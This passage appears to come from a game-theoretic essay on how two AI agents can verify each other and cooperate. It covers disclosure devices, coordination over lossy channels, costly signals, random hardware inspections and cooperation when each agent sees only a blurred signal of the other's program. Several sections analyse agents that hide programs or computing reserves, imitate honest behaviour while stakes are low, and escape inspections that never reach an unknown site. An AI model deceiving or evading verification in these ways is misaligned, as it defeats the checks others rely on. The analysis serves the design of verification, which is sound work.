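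DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries in this position. Country 1 proposes a division of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, war breaks out whenever the army is strong. Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 could then make a sneak attack, which is too risky while it has to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the unravelling that reveals the quality of goods in a market doesn't happen.

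In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a device that reads the other devices before it discloses anything. Country 2's device can be written to admit inspectors only if country 1's device will accept a certain division and refrain from the sneak attack. Neither country has to go first, because each device discloses only to devices that will cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games, which shows that the players can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their private information.

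The devices in the theorem recognise one another by an exact match, like Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version, based on the randomised simulation described earlier. Each program runs the other to check whether it will disclose and how it will act, but with a small probability ε it discloses or cooperates without checking. The number of calls grows exponentially with each level of simulation, so the programs use shared random numbers to stop together.

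In this version, the chain is sure to end only once the random draw falls below ε at two levels in a row. With ε = 0.05, that takes 420 levels on average, and a finite agent would have to store and reuse answers to get through them. The most a player can gain by submitting a different program is

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. For u = 3 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.32. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers it to 0.06 but raises the average number of levels to 10,100.

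The framework assumes that disclosures are verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't disclose something false. The statement "I have at most 64 units" doesn't meet this condition, though an inspection of a known building may. DiGiovanni and Clifton also acknowledge that players would have to show that the code they share governs their behaviour.

Sharing code may also reveal information that a player wants to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This would protect A's secrets, but B would still not know what A owns outside the box.

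A and B should therefore trade their programs first, since the programs show whether their agreement depends on capacity. If it does, each can offer to admit the other's inspectors if the other admits its own.

### How many messages are enough

The agents also have to tell each other what they found, and messages can get lost. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on hills above a valley, and the first learns whether the enemy below is unprepared. If it is, they win by attacking together, but either would lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only through messengers, who may get lost. The first general sends an order to attack and waits for a confirmation. The second sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, so the first has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*,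 explain that if neither general will risk attacking alone, no system of unreliable messages will let them attack.

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that two players can fail to coordinate even if they accept a small risk. In Morris and Shin's version, each general gets 1 from a successful attack, 0 from staying put and −M from an attack that fails. If M is 4, attacking together gains 1 over staying put and attacking alone loses 4, as in the assurance game, so the threshold is again 0.8.

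Suppose the enemy has a 30 percent chance of being prepared, 1 percent of messages get lost, and each general confirms every message he receives.

1. The second general hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared or the order got lost, and the first explanation is 98 percent likely. He holds back.
2. The first general sends the order but gets no confirmation. Either the order or the confirmation got lost. The order is slightly more likely, because it had to survive before there was any confirmation to lose. The second general holds back if he didn't get the order, so the chance that he attacks is less than half. The first general holds back too.
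3. The second general confirms the order and hears nothing more. His confirmation probably got lost, in which case the first general holds back by step 2. So the second general also holds back.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations.

The generals never attack, even after 50 messages have arrived safely, and more reliable messengers don't help. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that the problem also persists with more realistic timing and more than two players.

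The problem disappears if the generals send fewer messages. Suppose the first general sends one order and attacks without waiting for a reply, and the second attacks if he receives the order. The first general is 99 percent sure he won't attack alone, which is well above the threshold. This works as long as no more than 20 percent of messages get lost. So a single message over a channel that loses one in ten is better than endless confirmations over a channel that loses one in a thousand.

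Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition that agents can meet in practice. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, explain that the condition replaces knowledge with belief of probability at least p. An event is common p-belief if each agent believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that the others do too, and so on.

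A and B don't have to check this tower one level at a time. They only need an event that can't happen unless the fact in question is true, and that, whenever it happens, both believe has happened with probability at least p. In the version with one order, "the order arrived" is such an event for p = 0.99, because the second general is certain of it and the first is 99 percent sure. With endless confirmations, no such event exists for any p of one half or more, because the last sender always thinks his message probably got lost.

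Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides, proves what follows for games. Suppose each player's part in an outcome is its best choice whenever it puts a probability of at least p on the others playing theirs. Then there is an equilibrium in which the players reach that outcome whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. Mutual cooperation in the assurance game meets this condition for p = 0.8. (Mutual holding back is still an equilibrium too, so the agents have to expect the better one.)

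This suggests that A and B should both receive the same report and act on it without asking for confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a similar arrangement in which a mediator informs both players. They can coordinate if the probability that a message fails is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

The agents also need to agree on a time. Morris and Shin consider generals whose messages always arrive, either at once or after a short delay, with equal probability. The generals have no synchronised clocks, and a general who attacks alone suffers losses until the other joins. So each wants to wait until it is certain the other has started, and neither ever attacks. A and B can avoid this by fixing a time on a shared clock instead of agreeing to act "one minute after the message".

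They should also limit the choice to two actions, so that a small doubt doesn't have to stop them from using what they know. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two people choose a meeting place anywhere along a street, and the best place depends on the weather. One of them has a very slightly unreliable forecast. In equilibrium, they must ignore the weather altogether, however good the forecast is. A and B might likewise have to ignore what they know if each could contribute any fraction of their resources.

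### Whether trust can start small

B cannot learn to trust A merely by watching it behave well when little is at stake, because an agent with a hidden program would also behave well while it waited for the stakes to rise. Good behaviour is evidence for B only if an agent that means harm would have to give up too much to imitate it.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled trust between states along these lines. One state reassures another with a costly signal, such as a concession that only a trustworthy state would make. The payoffs of the assurance game allow such a signal. If B cooperates, an honest A gets 3 instead of 1, so B's trust is worth 2 to it. A dishonest A, which will hold back, gets 2 instead of 1, so B's trust is worth only 1 to it. Suppose A can give up 1.5 before they play. An honest A that does so ends up with 1.5, which is better than the 1 it gets without trust. A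 dishonest A would end up with only 0.5, so it doesn't make the sacrifice. B can conclude that an agent that does is honest.

The signal must require a sacrifice greater than the value of trust to a dishonest agent and less than its value to an honest one. No sacrifice meets both conditions if the hidden program can also gain something outside the game, so that trust is worth 3 to its owner. None does in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, where B's cooperation is worth 3 to a defector and only 2 to a player that cooperates in return. The sacrifice must also hurt an agent with a hidden computing reserve as much as one without. Burning processor time would be a bad signal because it hurts the agent with the most hidden processors least.

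A could spread the cost over ten payments of 0.15, but B then has to wait for all ten before trusting A. If only honest agents start paying, the first payment shows that A is honest, and B has no reason to wait for the rest. But if B trusts A after one payment, a dishonest agent will spend 0.15 to gain 1. B therefore needs a program that commits it to waiting, and A has to be able to rely on that program.

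Talk can help in some conditions, even though it requires no sacrifice. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every player would most like neither side to arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does. Players differ in how inclined they are to arm, and each knows only its own inclination.

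In an earlier version of the paper, Baliga and Sjöström (2001) describe a "multiplier effect" through which a tiny chance of meeting a committed armer can make an arms race certain. For example, suppose agents' assurance thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.05, and each agent knows only its own.

- About 5 percent have a threshold above 1 and never cooperate. So the chance of meeting a cooperator is at most 95.2 percent.
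- Agents with a threshold above 0.952 therefore hold back as well, which lowers the chance to 90.7 percent.
- Agents with a threshold above 0.907 now hold back, and the chance falls to 86.4 percent.

This continues until nobody cooperates. If every agent were known to have a threshold of 0.8, the same 5 percent would not stop the other 95 percent from cooperating. A and B can stop fear from spreading by disclosing programs that show the probability at which each will cooperate, as long as those programs determine what they do.

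*Arms Races and Negotiations* also shows that if committed armers are rare enough, the players can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero by exchanging messages that don't directly affect payoffs. But this is only one equilibrium, and in another everyone ignores the messages. A 30 percent chance of a hidden program is also far from rare. Messages may keep honest agents from frightening each other, but an agent with a hidden program can send the same messages.

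### Six clean inspections

Suppose B starts out 70 percent sure that A has no reserve, and that A will hold back only if it has one. B arranges a check that an agent without a reserve always passes. Let q be the probability that an agent with a reserve passes too. If A passes, the probability that it has no reserve becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q).

This reaches 0.8 when q is at most 7/12, or about 0.58, so the check can miss more than half of all reserves and still be good enough. A test of A's performance can't meet this limit, because an agent with a reserve can imitate an honest one perfectly, which makes q equal to 1.

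Several weak checks can replace a stronger one. If A has a reserve and each independent inspection of its hardware finds the reserve with probability 0.1, A passes n inspections with probability 0.9^n.

| Clean inspections | Chance that a reserve escapes them all | B's confidence that A has none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 81.4% |
| 11 | 31.4% | 88.1% |

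Five clean inspections leave B just short of the threshold, and six are enough.

The inspections have to be independent, however. If a reserve is in a building that nobody knows about, inspectors are no more likely to find it on their sixth visit to A's known site than on their first. If B thinks that more than 58 percent of possible reserves are out of the inspectors' reach, no number of visits is enough. Honest agents can also fail inspections. If they fail each one 2 percent of the time, B needs seven clean inspections, and an honest agent has a 13 percent chance of failing at least one of them.

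B's confidence in A's hardware is not yet confidence that A will cooperate. An A with no reserve still holds back unless it has enough confidence in B. Suppose inspectors visit both agents six times and send each agent a report with all the results. An agent that doesn't receive its report remains only 70 percent sure about the other, so it holds back. Let x be the probability that a report goes missing. After receiving a clean report, B puts the probability of A's cooperation at

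0.814 × (1 − x).

This is at least 0.8 only if x is below about 1.8 percent. If 5 percent of reports go missing, each agent needs eight clean inspections instead of six. If B keeps its findings about A secret, an honest A cannot know that B is ready to cooperate, so the inspections may achieve nothing.

### When to stop

After six clean inspections, a seventh is worth about 0.074 to B. It changes B's decision only if it finds a reserve, which has a probability of 0.186 × 0.1. B then holds back and gets 1 instead of −3, a gain of 4. If each inspection lowers B's payoff by 0.1, B should stop at six. If each lowers it by 0.05, B should stop at eleven, because a twelfth would be worth only 0.047. B still has some doubt when it stops in either case. With six inspections, about 16 percent of all agents that B might face have a reserve and pass.

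Instead of raising its confidence, B could try to lower the threshold. Morris and Shin point out that the generals have a much easier problem if each also suffers when he leaves the other to attack alone. With M = 4, the threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.44. A and B could get a similar effect with deposits. Suppose an agent that holds back while the other cooperates has to pay the other f. The threshold becomes

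(4 − f) / 5.

With f = 0.5 it is 0.7, and B can cooperate without inspection. This works only if a third party holds the deposits and can see who held back.

This confidence gives B no reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if A's action doesn't depend on B's program. At a confidence of 0.814, B expects 1.44 from cooperating and 2.44 from defecting, and defecting is better by 1 at every other confidence level too.

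If B has no reserve either, its disclosed program determines its action. Suppose an honest A runs DUPOC(k), the program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, while a dishonest A shows the same text but defects. If B also runs DUPOC(k), it gets 2 from an honest A and −1 from a dishonest one, or 1.44 on average. If B discloses a program that always defects, an honest A will defect too, and B gets 0. B therefore does better by running DUPOC(k) whenever it thinks the probability that A is honest is above one third. But a B with a reserve could also show DUPOC(k) and defect, which would raise its average back to 2.44. In this game, B's inspections of A help only if A can inspect B well enough to believe B's commitment.

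### Inspect at random

So far, we have assumed that A has already chosen whether to keep a hidden program, leaving B with a 30 percent doubt. If A is still deciding, the possibility of inspection can deter it. The program described earlier raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 if B doesn't find it, but lowers it to 1 if B does, so it isn't worth keeping if B would find it more than a third of the time. Together, four of the inspections above would find it with probability 0.34, which is enough to deter A. B needed six to be reassured when A had already chosen.

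B can inspect only some of the time, as long as A can't predict when. Suppose B carries out either ten inspections, which together find a reserve with probability 0.65, or none. B then needs to inspect in just over 51 percent of cases.

The difficulty is that an inspector has little reason to inspect someone who has been deterred. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. If A never cheats, B saves money by staying at home, and if B stays at home, A cheats. In equilibrium both act at random. Finding a hidden program saves B 4, so if the ten inspections cost B 0.5 in total, A cheats with probability

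0.5 / (4 × 0.65) ≈ 0.19.

That leaves B 81 percent sure of A, barely above the threshold. B can do better by disclosing a program that commits it to inspecting 55 percent of the time. A then has no reason to cheat. But the 55 percent figure depends on B knowing what A could gain. If a successful attack were worth 10 to A instead of 4, B would have to find hidden programs 78 percent of the time.

### Cooperating with a blurred view of the other program

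An agent may also be unsure which program the other is running. Duclaux and colleagues tested how sure agents must be to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used the eight programs from their full-transparency simulations, including DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k) and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Instead of its opponent's code, each program received a belief, a list of the probabilities that it was facing each of the eight programs.

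Each program works out what it would do against every candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a caution parameter, α. For example, a version of DUPOC(k) with α = 0.8 might assign probability 0.5 to facing another DUPOC(k), 0.35 to facing an unconditional cooperator and 0.15 to facing an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with either of the first two, and their probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates.

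Duclaux and colleagues blurred the programs' view in two ways. Behavioural signals make it hard to tell apart programs that act differently against few opponents. DUPOC(k) and an unconditional defector, for example, act differently against only three of the eight opponents, so a blurred behavioural signal can easily make one look like the other. Syntactic signals make it hard to tell apart programs with similar code. To compare the two kinds of signal, they measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Transparency ranges from 0, where a program learns nothing from the signal, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces.

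They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and caution over nine levels. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and repeated the population simulations. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
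| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these levels was abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at 0.48 and above, but no population ended there.

Below the critical level, populations normally ended in mutual defection, but with behavioural signals there were three narrow ranges where they never settled. At α = 0.8, for example, this happened between 0.13 and 0.15. The populations kept cycling among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

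The single critical level also depends on the table's assumption that certificates for the failed proof searches don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but more cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where full cooperation isn't possible.

B can't simply adopt 0.48 as a target. The critical levels come from one set of eight programs, and they differ between the two kinds of signal even when both remove the same amount of uncertainty. Duclaux and colleagues also chose the value of the caution parameter, whereas the 0.8 threshold in the assurance game follows from the payoffs. And a program that couldn't be exploited when it could read its opponent's code can be exploited here, because its opponent may not be one of those it counted as cooperative.

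The signals in the experiment also always depend on the program a player actually submits. If A had a hidden program that changed its action without changing the signal, B couldn't detect the deviation. If both agents had such programs, mutual defection would again be the only pure outcome. B therefore gains more from a rough signal that any hidden program would affect, such as an inspection of A's hardware, than from a detailed description of the program A chooses to show.
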